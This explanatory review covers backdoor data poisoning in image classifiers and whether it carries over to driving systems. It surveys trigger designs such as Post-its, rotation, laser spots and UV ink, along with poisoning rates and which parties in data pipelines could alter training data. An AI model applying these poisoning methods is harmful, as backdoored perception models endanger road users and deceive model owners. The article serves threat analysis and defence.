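# Do backdoor triggers carry over from image classification to driving and other domains, and what must be altered in the training data?

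## What a backdoor trigger is, and what it means for one to carry over

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, an object, a motion or a phrase. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Many poisoning attacks make a model perform worse overall, but a backdoored model performs well until the trigger appears. The attacker therefore has to tamper with the training data and later get the trigger into the finished model's input.

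Tampering with training data can be easy. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders collect material from anonymous, unverified web sources, where an outsider can leave corrupted examples for a crawler to pick up.

Most early research concerned image classification, the task of giving a whole picture one label from a fixed list, and triggers often work very well there. A driving system, by contrast, finds objects, follows lanes, estimates where other road users will go and chooses an action, sometimes using laser measurements as well as camera images. Whether the results for image classifiers apply to such a system depends on what the experiments measured.

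### The street-sign experiment

According to NIST, the first backdoor poisoning attack already involved driving. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, each with a box around the sign and a label of stop, speed limit or warning. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a small picture near the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". The picture was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note on a real sign. They trained a separate model for each picture on a mixture of clean and altered images.

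On new images of stop signs with the trigger pasted on, the three models classified the signs as speed-limit signs 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 percent of the time. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 percent, against 90.0 percent for a model without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only the average would have noticed little. Checking each class would have revealed a drop in the bomb model's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, which was 76.3 percent, against 88.3 percent for the model without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues also examined a related model, trained to mislabel any sign that carried the yellow square, and found that it had learned the square as a separate feature, with groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

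They then stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence, although the only triggers in its training images were squares added by editing. This one photograph of one sign shows that a trigger can carry over from an edited image to a real object, but not how often that happens at other distances and angles or in other light.

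This experiment also assumed a powerful attacker. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model, so the attacker could change the training settings or even set the model's parameters by hand. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, they had to adjust the settings in some runs before training would converge. The street-sign result therefore does not settle what a data-only attacker (one who can change the training data but not the training code, the loss function or the finished model) could do.

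A backdoor also differs from the better-known attack of designing a sticker that fools a model nobody has tampered with. In that attack, the attacker must search for a pattern that exploits mistakes the model already makes. An attacker who controls training can choose any sticker and teach the model to respond to it, as Gu, Liu and colleagues stress in the later journal version of the paper. Whether a backdoor can exist in another system therefore depends at least as much on the training data as on the sticker.

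### What training does with poisoned examples

To train a model is to adjust its parameters until the loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels, is as small as possible. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the objective for a poisoned dataset as a clean loss plus an attack loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)$$

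Here θ is the model's parameters and ℓ is the loss on one example. The clean loss runs over n ordinary images x_i with their true labels y_i. The attack loss runs over m images x′_j that contain the trigger, all labelled with the attacker's target class y_t. Ordinary training minimises the total loss over whatever examples it receives, so the attacker doesn't need to change the training code. A large network can make both losses small by classifying the sign correctly when there is no sticker and outputting y_t when there is one.

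The fraction m/(n+m) is the poisoning rate, and it determines the weight of the attack loss in the total loss. A reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. For example, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, replaced 10 percent of the images in one class of a flower dataset, or about 2 percent of the whole training set.

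Researchers judge the outcome by two basic measures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. The attacker wants both to be high. An attack success rate needs a baseline from models without a backdoor. Wenger and colleagues worked with ten people's faces, and their models without a backdoor scored 10 percent, the rate expected if the ten names were equally common. When an attack fails, the model may still give a wrong label, so *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences, separately counts the triggered images that still receive their true label.

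The street-sign attack was dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images have wrong labels. Anyone comparing the pictures with their labels would see stop signs marked as speed-limit signs. Clean-label poisoning leaves every label correct. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) traces one version to early work on the problem. The attacker takes images that already belong to the target class, weakens the natural features that identify it, and adds the trigger, so the model learns to rely on the trigger instead. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, who can submit data that somebody else will label.

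Triggers also differ in how they get into the image. A digital trigger is a pattern edited into the image file, and to set it off later the attacker must edit the images that reach the deployed system, which is hard to do to a car on the road. A physical trigger is a real object in the scene that the sensor records. Wenger and colleagues tested physical triggers with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects. They assumed an attacker who could tamper only with the training data, including its labels. With 25 percent of the training images poisoned, six of the objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, reached attack success rates of 98 percent or more in one common model design. Clip-on earrings reached only 69 percent because they hung at the edge of the face, where the models were less sensitive. Even within one task, the method's success depended on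 where the object sat.

### Five things "generalise" can mean

In the weakest sense, a trigger carries over if it works on images the model did not see in training. Every attack success rate given so far measures this. A single trigger can also produce several target classes. In one version of the digit experiment, the same mark made the model label each digit as the next one up more than 99 percent of the time.

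Going from an edited image to a real object is harder, and the evidence conflicts. Besides the Post-it photograph, there is Wenger and colleagues' finding that people wearing a real object could set off backdoors trained on images with that object edited in. But Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks trained with a fixed trigger are far less effective once the trigger's position or appearance changes, as it will in front of a camera. Wu and colleagues found that position can matter even without a camera. On one standard dataset, a backdoor trained with a patch in the top left corner responded to a patch in the top right but not to one at the bottom, though this pattern did not appear on another dataset. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work by Doan and colleagues in which synthetic triggers carried over poorly to physical traffic signs, and adding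 photographs of real triggers to the poisoned data reduced the gap. The most likely explanation is that a trigger works in the physical world when the training examples already contain the variation that the camera will produce.

A backdoor can carry over to another model in the sense that the same poisoned data works on a different architecture. Truong and colleagues found that success varied widely with the architecture, the trigger and the dataset. A backdoor can also carry over by surviving when someone retrains the model for a new purpose. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign model on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9 percent without the trigger and 61.6 percent with it, while the accuracy of a model without the backdoor fell only from 72.7 to 70.2 percent. (The 25 percent drop in the paper's abstract fits a strengthened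 version, in which they amplified the trigger-sensitive neurons by hand. An attacker who controls only the training data cannot do this.) When Truong and colleagues retrained backdoored models on a small clean dataset for the same task, a few passes through the data made most backdoors ineffective, though one architecture kept an attack success rate of almost 20 percent.

Last, a trigger might carry over to another task or another sensor. Only this is transfer across domains, and none of the other findings establishes it, because they all involve models that take in a camera image and output a class, even when the signs change from American to Swedish. With a path planner or a laser scanner, the input, the output or both are different. The method is most of what could carry over, since nobody turns a finished sign classifier into a path planner. An attacker would have to use a similar trigger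 and make a similar change to the training data in the new domain. Only experiments in that domain can show whether this works.

In their survey, Li and colleagues set out a general framework for poisoning attacks on image classifiers. They say it extends easily to other tasks, such as speech recognition, but they don't cover that extension. In principle they are right, because the two-part objective above holds for any model that learns from examples. In practice, the difficulty is changing y_t, which is just one entry in a list of names in image classification but may be much larger in other tasks.

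### What a label is at each stage of driving

In *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2022) divide driving systems into modular and end-to-end ones. Modular systems split the work among several models, while end-to-end systems use one model or a group of models to go from sensor data to a driving decision. Each step in a modular system has different training labels. Perception works out what is around the vehicle, prediction estimates how those objects will move, planning chooses a course and control carries it out.

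| Stage | What the model puts out | What a training label is |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: classification | the name of a sign or object | a class |
| Perception: object detection | every object in the scene, with its place and name | a set of boxes, each with a class |
| Perception: lane detection | the course of the lane markings | points along each line |
| Prediction | where other road users will go | the path each one actually took |
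| Planning | a course for the vehicle itself | the future path a driver took |
| Control | steering, throttle and brake | the action a driver took |

In the lower rows of the table, the label is part of the recording rather than an annotator's opinion. In imitation learning, where a model learns to drive by copying people, Cao and colleagues describe the data as pairs of a situation and the action that a human expert took in it. Falsifying such a label means changing the record of what happened on the road, and a false path still has to look like something a vehicle could do. Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning are also harder to distinguish here, because an attacker who really does brake whenever a certain object is in view produces recordings in which every label is true.

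Some planners learn by reinforcement, from a reward for good outcomes, and have no labels in this sense. For robots and other embodied systems, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists backdoor attacks on states, actions, rewards and environments as well as on images. *BadDreamer* (2026) separates attacks on what a vehicle sees or does next, the subject of most earlier work, from attacks on how it forecasts the future.

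### Four questions to ask of any domain

What must be altered in the training data depends on the task. For a sign classifier, an attacker changes a patch of pixels and the one-word label. For a model that predicts motion, the attacker may have to change a series of positions over several seconds, which must match the video and laser data from the same moments.

What an attacker can change depends on their role. Someone who supplies a dataset controls the examples and perhaps the labels. Someone who trains the model for a customer also controls the training procedure, and someone who supplies a finished model controls nearly everything. A result obtained with more access does not show that someone with less could repeat it.

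A trigger must be something the sensor can record reliably. Even for cameras, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. All of these change within seconds as a vehicle moves, and Cao and colleagues add weather, light and the combined use of several sensors to the difficulties. A flat square of yellow paper is easy for a camera to pick up, but LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, does not record colour and would detect very little there.

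How to measure a backdoor's success depends on the type of model. For a classifier, attack success rate is enough. For an object detector, it also matters whether the model still reports the true object alongside the false one. For a planner, the measure is where the vehicle goes, which a wrong label in one frame may not change if the next frame corrects it. Gu and colleagues measured the label a model gave to a stop sign, but not whether a car would have driven through the junction without stopping.

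## What has been shown in image classification

The first backdoor attacks on image classifiers aimed at one target class at a time. An attacker poisoning the street-sign data had to decide in advance that stop signs would be classified as speed-limit signs, and any other mistake would have needed its own poisoned images. Most such attacks alter more than 0.1 percent of the training images to reach a single class. Reaching every class of a large dataset this way would mean poisoning over 10 percent of it, according to Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*. Their method reaches most of a thousand classes by poisoning 0.16 percent of the images.

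### A trigger for every class

In this threat model, the attacker can alter some images and labels in a dataset scraped from the web, but cannot see the model that the victim trains on it. The attacker has a surrogate, a publicly available classifier that has probably learned features similar to those of the victim's model.

Schneider and colleagues passed 25 images of each class through the surrogate and recorded the list of numbers that it computes just before it chooses a class. These lists are long, so they used a statistical method, linear discriminant analysis, to compress each one to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes. Averaging the compressed lists within a class y gives the class mean M_y, and averaging all the class means gives a central point c. Each class then gets a code of 30 bits:

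$$b_i(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M_{y,i}>c_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad i=1,\dots,30$$

Each bit of a class's code records whether the class lies above or below the centre on one feature. The trigger for a class is a picture of its code, either a small black-and-white grid in the top left corner that covers 3.8 percent of the image or a set of coloured blocks blended faintly over the whole image. To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes any image, draws the target class's code on it and changes the label to that class.

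Similar classes have similar codes, so their triggers also look alike. What a model learns from one class about a black square in a certain place helps it with every other class whose code has the same square. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues built an ordinary version of the attack that gives each class a random pattern. These patterns have nothing in common, so the model must learn each one from its own few examples.

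They tested both on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below are attack success rates averaged over all 1,000 target classes.

| Poisoned images | Share of training images | Grid, coded | Grid, random | Blended, coded | Blended, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% | 74.9% | 0.1% |
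| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% | 92.9% | 0.1% |

The 2,000 poisoned images amounted to only two per class. Poisoning did not reduce accuracy on clean images, which was 68.9 percent for the backdoored model and 68.5 percent for a model trained on clean data.

The success rate averaged 80.1 percent but varied widely between classes. Half the classes had rates of about 98 percent or more, while at least one had a rate of zero, so an attacker could not count on reaching a particular class. With enough examples, the random grid works better than the coded one, because 30 bits are too few to give every class a different code. But the random grid either works fully or not at all. The model learned it only after about 70 passes through the data, when it had begun to overfit, so a developer who stopped training earlier would have avoided the backdoor without knowing about it.

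On larger versions of ImageNet, with the number of poisoned images fixed at 12,000, the coded grid succeeded 99.7 percent of the time with 2,000 classes, 91.8 percent with 4,000 and 47.3 percent with 6,000. The random grid did as well with 2,000 classes but almost never succeeded on the larger datasets. The paper's abstract says the attack controls models with up to 6,000 classes while poisoning 0.15 percent of the data, which is generous given that it succeeded less than half the time with 6,000. The number of poisoned images per class also fell from six to two as the number of classes increased, so the test cannot separate the two effects. Schneider and colleagues expect still larger datasets to need a smaller share of poisoned images, but their results so far don't establish that.

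### How one class's trigger helps another

Schneider and colleagues tested whether poisoning some classes makes the triggers for other classes work better. They poisoned exactly one image in each of 100 ImageNet classes and varied the amount of poisoning in the other 900. With little poisoning elsewhere, the triggers for the 100 classes hardly ever worked. With 4,600 poisoned images in the whole dataset, they worked 72.8 percent of the time. When the attacker put the additional poisoned images into only 100 other classes, the triggers still worked 67.7 percent of the time. Random patterns showed no such effect.

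Checking only a dataset's most sensitive classes may not be enough to catch this. One poisoned image among hundreds of stop signs is easy to miss, and most of the images that make it effective could be under labels that nobody checks.

Schneider and colleagues show transfer only between the labels of one model. The trigger is digital, and the grid always appears in the same corner at the same size. They trained every model from scratch and leave open whether the attack works when someone fine-tunes an existing model, as many developers now do. They also assume the attacker has a surrogate about as accurate as the victim's model. Such a surrogate can be downloaded for free for a common photographic task, but may not be available for a specialised sensor.

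### Real objects on faces

Physical triggers have needed a much higher poisoning rate. Wenger and colleagues had to poison 15 to 25 percent of their training images before most of their seven everyday objects worked reliably as triggers on faces. The dataset was small, so a rate of 25 percent comes to roughly 140 poisoned photographs. Only 535 of the 3,205 photographs showed a volunteer without a trigger object, and 80 percent of those went into training. In a smaller test with nine classes of objects and a smiley sticker as the trigger, poisoning 10 percent of the training images was enough for a success rate above 90 percent.

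The failure of the clip-on earrings is the most informative result, because it suggests that triggers work better on the face. Two temporary tattoos of similar size worked well, so size was not the problem. When Wenger and colleagues edited images to move the triggers, earrings succeeded 99 percent of the time on the face and 69 percent off it. Sunglasses fell from 99 to 81 percent when moved off the face, and a bandana from 98 to 72 percent. The image regions that most influenced the model's answers also lay on the face, even in a model trained on the earrings. More poisoning did not solve the problem, because poisoning 40 percent of the training images brought the earrings to 80 percent success but lowered accuracy on clean images to 75 percent.

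A trigger seems to work best in the part of the image that matters most for the task, which in face recognition is the middle of the face. This region will differ in other tasks, so an object's success on faces does not reliably predict its success elsewhere. Model design also matters. A strip of white tape reached 98 percent with one design and 81 percent with another.

An attacker may control only part of a dataset, as a single crowdworker would. To simulate this, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures from an existing collection and let the attacker add photographs of the volunteers only. A quarter of these photographs showed the trigger and were labelled as one chosen public figure. The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time with sunglasses, 97 to 99 percent with the bandana and the two tattoos, 85 percent with coloured dots and 68 percent with white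 tape. An attacker who controlled 10 of the 75 classes could therefore get people misidentified as someone whose own photographs the attacker had never touched. As with the universal attack, this makes it risky to inspect only the class that needs protecting.

The attacker may not need photographs of real objects. When Wenger and colleagues trained models on images with sunglasses and bandanas edited in, the attack's success with the real objects closely tracked its success with the edited ones. For this task, editing could replace the most laborious part of the attack, though digital substitutes have worked less well with object detectors.

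However, the conditions were favourable. The same ten people and the same objects appeared in training and testing, and most of the photographs were well-lit headshots taken from straight ahead. Still, the larger objects kept working as triggers when the researchers blurred or compressed the test images or added noise, sometimes even after the model had begun to misidentify people without a trigger.

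### Cropped traffic signs

The nearest driving equivalent is a model that classifies traffic signs already cropped from street scenes. This is still image classification, because the model assigns one class to each image.

A trigger can be the angle of an object, with nothing added to it. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker who could add mislabelled images to a German dataset of 39,211 training images in 43 classes, but who did not control the training or know the model. They rotated pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limits of 20. With four such pictures, or 0.01 percent of the training images, the model gave the false label to 69 percent of stop signs turned by 45 degrees. With about 20 pictures, this rose to 90 percent.

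The attack probably needs so few examples because hardly any signs in the ordinary data are tilted 45 degrees, so there are almost no correctly labelled examples to counteract the false label. A 15-degree tilt is much closer to how real signs lean, and four poisoned images at that angle gave a success rate of only 15 percent. The attack also needs more poisoned images if it has to work on every kind of sign. Poisoning 3 percent of the training images gave a success rate of 89 percent at 45 degrees.

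Wu, Wang and colleagues then turned a real stop sign to each angle and photographed it 30 times. At 45 degrees, 94 percent of the photographs set off the backdoor in the model trained on about 20 poisoned images, even though those images had been made by editing, which rotates the background along with the sign. At 15 degrees, 52 percent did at the same poisoning rate.

Many developers train on randomly altered copies of their images to make a model less sensitive to such changes. When the trigger was a rotation, adding rotated copies stopped the attack at the trigger's angle if the range of rotations included that angle. A narrower range did not help or made the attack more successful. In one test, random rotations of up to 30 degrees raised the success rate of a 90-degree trigger from 86 to 97 percent. Even a wide enough range could shift the backdoor to other angles instead of removing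 it. A model poisoned at 30 degrees and trained with rotations of up to 45 degrees responded to signs turned by 65 to 80 degrees. Training on every possible angle prevents this, but it tends to reduce accuracy on clean images because an arrow's direction is part of a sign's meaning.

#### Laser light

In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the spot from a laser pointer as a trigger, which appears only briefly, unlike a tilted sign. They drew spots on 806 of 16,130 cropped images of Chinese signs, or 5 percent, and labelled these as "stop and yield". To test the models, they took 676 photographs of real signs with real laser spots in three colours.

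At first, fewer than 40 percent of the photographs set off the backdoor. Changing how the drawn spots looked, and especially scattering them over the sign instead of always centring them, raised this to 90.5 percent for red, 93.2 percent for green and 95.3 percent for blue. These rates probably overstate how often the attack would succeed in practice, because Xu and colleagues chose the settings by training models and scoring them on the same photographs used for the final success rates, and assumed that the attacker might know the victim's model design. When they reused the settings on three other designs, the rates ranged from 71 to 99.5 percent, again on the same photographs.

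Xu and colleagues also found that replacing some of the drawn spots in the training data with photographs of real spots lowered the success rate, whereas photographs of real triggers helped in the work on traffic signs by Doan and colleagues. The variety of the triggers may explain both results. Drawn spots are easy to vary, which Xu and colleagues give as the likely reason for their result, while photographs help when the edited triggers are too uniform.

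Some of the failures came from the light. An overexposed blue spot could resemble the arrow on another sign, so the model gave that sign's label instead of the one the attacker chose. The model also missed spots that were too bright or too dim. The colour had to match the one used in training, and a model trained on red spots responded to green ones only 5 percent of the time.

#### Fluorescent ink

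In *FRBAT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues tested a trigger made of ink that stays transparent until ultraviolet light falls on it. Their attacker can change training data but knows nothing about the model. They edited irregular green shapes onto 5 percent of the training images in German, Belgian and Chinese sign datasets. On edited test images, the attack succeeded about 97 percent of the time for each dataset, averaged across four model designs.

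The outdoor results depended on light and distance. By day, the attack succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time at one and two metres. At three and four metres the pattern was not clearly visible, and the paper gives no daytime rate. At night, the attack succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time up to three metres, and 50 to 100 percent at four, depending on the angle. These figures are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each comes from about ten trials. A car normally has to read a sign from much further away than four metres.

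Poisoning 1 percent of the images gave a success rate of 91 percent on the German data but only 9 percent on the Belgian. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to dataset size, since 1 percent of a small dataset is very few images. A rate that works on one collection of signs may therefore fail on another.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report much longer distances for the same kind of trigger. Their attack succeeded on at least 94 percent of 104 photographs taken from five metres, and the rate fell sharply only beyond 20 metres. But their attacker controls the whole training process and gives the victim a finished model. The attacked models are also object detectors and vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, so the longer range cannot be attributed to the ink alone. The main test used ambient light of 1,000 lux, well below full daylight.

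| Trigger | What the attacker could do | Success on real signs | Where it weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Wu, Wang and colleagues) | Add mislabelled images, 0.05% of the training set | 94% at 45 degrees | Small tilts, blur, training on rotated copies |
| Laser spot (Xu and colleagues) | Alter 5% of images and labels, perhaps knowing the model design | 90.5 to 95.3% | Glare, faint spots, a different colour |
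| Ink under ultraviolet light (Wu, Liu and colleagues) | Alter 5% of images and labels | 90 to 100% at up to 2 m by day | Daylight beyond 2 m, low poisoning rates on a small dataset |
| Ink under ultraviolet light (Yuan and colleagues) | Control the whole training process | At least 94% at 5 m | Beyond 20 m |

The success rates in the table are close together and are a poor guide to which attack is the greater threat. Rotation needed one hundredth of the poisoning rate used for the laser and the ink, but its success rate covers only stop signs, and someone has to turn the sign by hand. The laser works from a distance, but its success rate depends on the tuning. The evidence that an attacker could succeed by altering only the training data is strongest for rotation, because its photographs were not used to design the poisoned images.

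### Physical triggers with correct labels

All the attacks so far are dirty-label. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) asked whether a real object can be a trigger when every label is correct. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, and 2,000 photographs of cats, most of them with a tennis ball, a phone or a book.

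The obvious method is to add photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses, labelled with that person's own name, in the hope that the model will associate the sunglasses with the name. For four of the five pairs of people that Dao, Le and colleagues tried, the success rate was zero, probably because the model could already identify the target from the face and so didn't learn to rely on the sunglasses. The success rate for the fifth pair was 81.5 percent, but the model made the same mistake 26 percent of the time even without any added photographs. The researchers suspect that the target's ordinary photographs included similar-looking glasses, which would have taught the model part of the association by accident.

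Their most effective method leaves the sunglasses trigger out of the training data. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels of the target person's images, optimised so that training on the altered images pushes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled photographs of someone else in sunglasses would. This approximates a dirty-label attack, although every label is correct.

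With the larger of two limits on the pixel changes, sunglasses succeeded 85 to 100 percent of the time across the five pairs, compared with zero to 98 percent with the smaller limit. A tennis ball meant to make the model classify cats as other animals succeeded only 5 to 36 percent of the time, even with the larger limit. Dao, Le and colleagues attribute the difference to sunglasses covering features that identify a face, while a tennis ball leaves most of the cat in view. The poisoning rates of 5 or 10 percent are shares of the target class's images, not of the whole training set, so they look higher than they would if calculated as in the other experiments.

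An attacker who keeps the training labels correct needs more access. They must know the model's architecture and have photographs of the trigger together with the person or animal that the model is supposed to misidentify. The resulting backdoor was also less precise, since unintended objects or people could set it off, which gives the victim a chance to notice that something is wrong.

A later version of this work, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* by Dao, Doan and Wong, explains why real objects are harder to learn as triggers than edited patterns. A model can memorise a fixed digital pattern because it is the same in every image, but a tennis ball changes in size, colour, lighting and position between photographs, so the model has to learn what the ball looks like in general. The paper mentions traffic signs as a natural application, but the experiments in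 both versions used only faces and animals. How well a clean-label physical trigger would work on a road sign is still unknown.

### What the classification task makes easy

Each image in these classification experiments has exactly one label, so changing that label makes the whole image a training example of the wrong class. After training, the trigger has to change only one prediction. Because that prediction applies to the whole image, the trigger doesn't need to be attached to a particular object. The universal attack relies on this when it places a grid in the corner of an image, away from the photograph's subject.

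The subject of the image is also usually large and central. Xu and colleagues cropped their photographs until the sign was complete and centred and filled most of the frame. The face photographs were already close to this format. Earrings failed as a trigger in them, which shows how much less effective a trigger can be at the edge of the subject.

Cropping also keeps the scale nearly constant. Xu and colleagues took their photographs from 5 to 30 metres away, but after cropping and resizing, near and far signs come out at about the same size, and so do their triggers. When Wu, Liu and colleagues reduced the trigger's inked area from 5 to 1 percent of the picture, the success rate fell from 95 to 53 percent on the German signs and from 95 to 6 percent on the Belgian ones, but changed little on the Chinese ones. In the full view from a car's camera, a sign 50 metres away covers about a hundredth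 of the area it covers at 5 metres, and the system has to find it in the scene before cropping it.

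## Who can alter the training data, and how much they must alter

The attackers in the image-classification experiments altered anything from four images to 40 percent of the training set, and the researchers assumed they had the access to do so, as is usual. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature assumes an attacker can modify the dataset and studies the damage that follows. Whether an attacker could actually modify the data depends on how it reached the model.

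A dataset owner can find out who could alter the training data by following it from the scene to the finished model. A sensor records the scene, someone selects which recordings to keep, people or programs label them, and a developer downloads the result and trains on it, often starting from a model that somebody else trained. At each step, the owner needs to know who can change the data, a smaller group than those who can read it. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists adding, deleting and altering examples, flipping labels, and intercepting data during collection as attacks. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, distinguishes three routes of attack that also exist in driving: supplying poisoned data, supplying a backdoored base model, and tampering with the environment where somebody else collects data.

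### Images gathered from the web

Publishers distribute many large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name on a list expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the same address.

Carlini and colleagues checked ten such collections. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million images. For $1,000, the buyer could have controlled at least 0.05 percent. New collections are exposed too, because domains can expire while the list is being gathered. The list for COYO-700M took nearly a year to gather, and on the day it came out, expired domains costing less than $1,000 already hosted 0.1 percent of its images. The researchers also bought a few domains from each collection, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that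 they could have poisoned.

The buyer controls the picture but not the caption, which stays in the publisher's list. An attacker can still create wrong labels by choosing addresses whose captions already name the desired class and putting other pictures there. Carlini and colleagues tried this on their own copy of LAION-400M. When they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60 percent of the time. This attack targets one picture known in advance and uses no trigger, so a backdoor may need more images.

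Outsiders can also alter training data by timing their edits to Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers train on. Wikipedia copies articles into each snapshot in a predictable order, so a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5 percent of English articles, though they made no edits themselves and expected bans and rate limits to lower the figure. The same weakness would affect any dataset copied on a known schedule from a source that the public can edit.

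A search for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack found none. In the collection that could be checked most thoroughly, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements. Six of the ten collections have since added file fingerprints, which let users detect whether a picture has been changed.

### How driving data are collected and labelled

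Driving companies mostly record data with their own vehicles, so an outsider can't alter it by buying a web address. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) built the public dataset *nuScenes* by driving two electric cars around Boston and Singapore and picking 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand. The contractor Scale.ai labelled the scenes and staff of nuTonomy, the company behind the dataset, inspected the labels, so the people with most power over the labels were outside the company. The selection favoured rare objects, construction sites and jaywalkers, so an unusual scene staged by an attacker would have had a better chance of being included than an ordinary street.

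The robotaxi company Waymo built its Open Dataset in a similar way. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,150 scenes from three cities, 798 of them for training. Trained labellers hand-drew about 12 million boxes on the laser data and a similar number on the camera images, then reviewed them.

In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Waymo perception model on more than 50 million ten-second driving segments. A labelling program trained on human-labelled data produced most of the bounding boxes, and a later stage of training used 600,000 segments with human labels. Anyone who could corrupt the labelling program's training data might therefore affect far more labels than they altered directly. If the program learned a backdoor, it could write a wrong label wherever the trigger appeared in the driving logs. This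 is an inference from the design, as Li, Huang and colleagues did not study attacks.

#### Street images from the public

Contributed street imagery is much more open. Mapillary, a platform that collects street photographs for mapping, lets anyone upload them from a phone or dashcam. According to Mapillary's *Different upload methods*, the platform normally takes the place and time from the image file, so the contributor supplies those too. A contributor can photograph a scene they have arranged, edit the pixels before uploading, or send a whole sequence. According to Mapillary's *Blurring images*, anyone can ask to blur part of a picture, and the blurring algorithm can learn from each request.

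An uploaded picture is still unlikely to end up in a training set. For *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019), Ertler, Mislej and colleagues sampled pictures by country and location and kept them far apart, which limits how many can come from one person's drive. Fifteen trained annotators rejected unsuitable pictures, drew the boxes and named the signs, and at least two of them saw each sign. The dataset has 52,453 fully labelled pictures. By January 2024 Mapillary held about 170 million pictures for Germany alone, according to *StreetSurfaceVis* (2024), so a similar selection today would take fewer than one in 3,000 even if it used only German pictures.

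Careful labelling also leaves some honest mistakes. When a second annotator rechecked 5,000 of the pictures, 2.45 percent of the boxes did not mark a real sign. The rotated stop sign attack described earlier needed wrong labels on only 0.05 percent of the training images. The two kinds of error differ, but an audit that allows a label error rate of one or two percent could easily pass a dataset with enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor.

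#### People who add labels later

Some projects let volunteers label the data. For *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles seen by traffic cameras, three to nine people labelled each image, and the organisers mixed in images with known answers to check their work. A dishonest volunteer would have to override the labels of at least two others on every image.

Other teams often add new labels to an existing public dataset. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) labels what road users are doing in Waymo's recordings. Professional annotators wrote the labels, and software cross-checked them. For the driving descriptions in *Hint-AD* (2024), five annotators did all the human labelling in 126 hours, and a language model then varied the wording. If they shared the work equally, each annotator wrote a fifth of the descriptions, so one dishonest annotator could alter as large a share of the data as the attackers in most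 backdoor papers.

#### Simulated scenes and downloaded models

A simulator can compute labels from its own record of the scene. Someone who supplies a 3D object or a surface texture changes the simulated camera's images, but the labels stay correct. To make the labels wrong, they would have to change the simulator's code or the files it writes.

Developers also download models that others have trained and fine-tune them. Some could train from scratch instead. When Caesar and colleagues trained a laser-based detector, its overall score was 44.2 from random starting values and 44.8 or 44.9 from two sets of pretrained ones. Training from scratch is much less practical for a large video model, and *BadDreamer* names downloaded checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), outside driving logs and third-party pipelines as ways to attack one.

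### What each person in the chain can change

| Position | What they can change | What they normally cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone at the roadside | The scene | The recorded pixels afterwards, annotators' labels, training code |
| Contributor of street images | The scene, pixels and sequences in their own uploads | Which uploads a dataset uses, and their labels |
| Buyer of an expired domain | The pictures it hosts | The captions |
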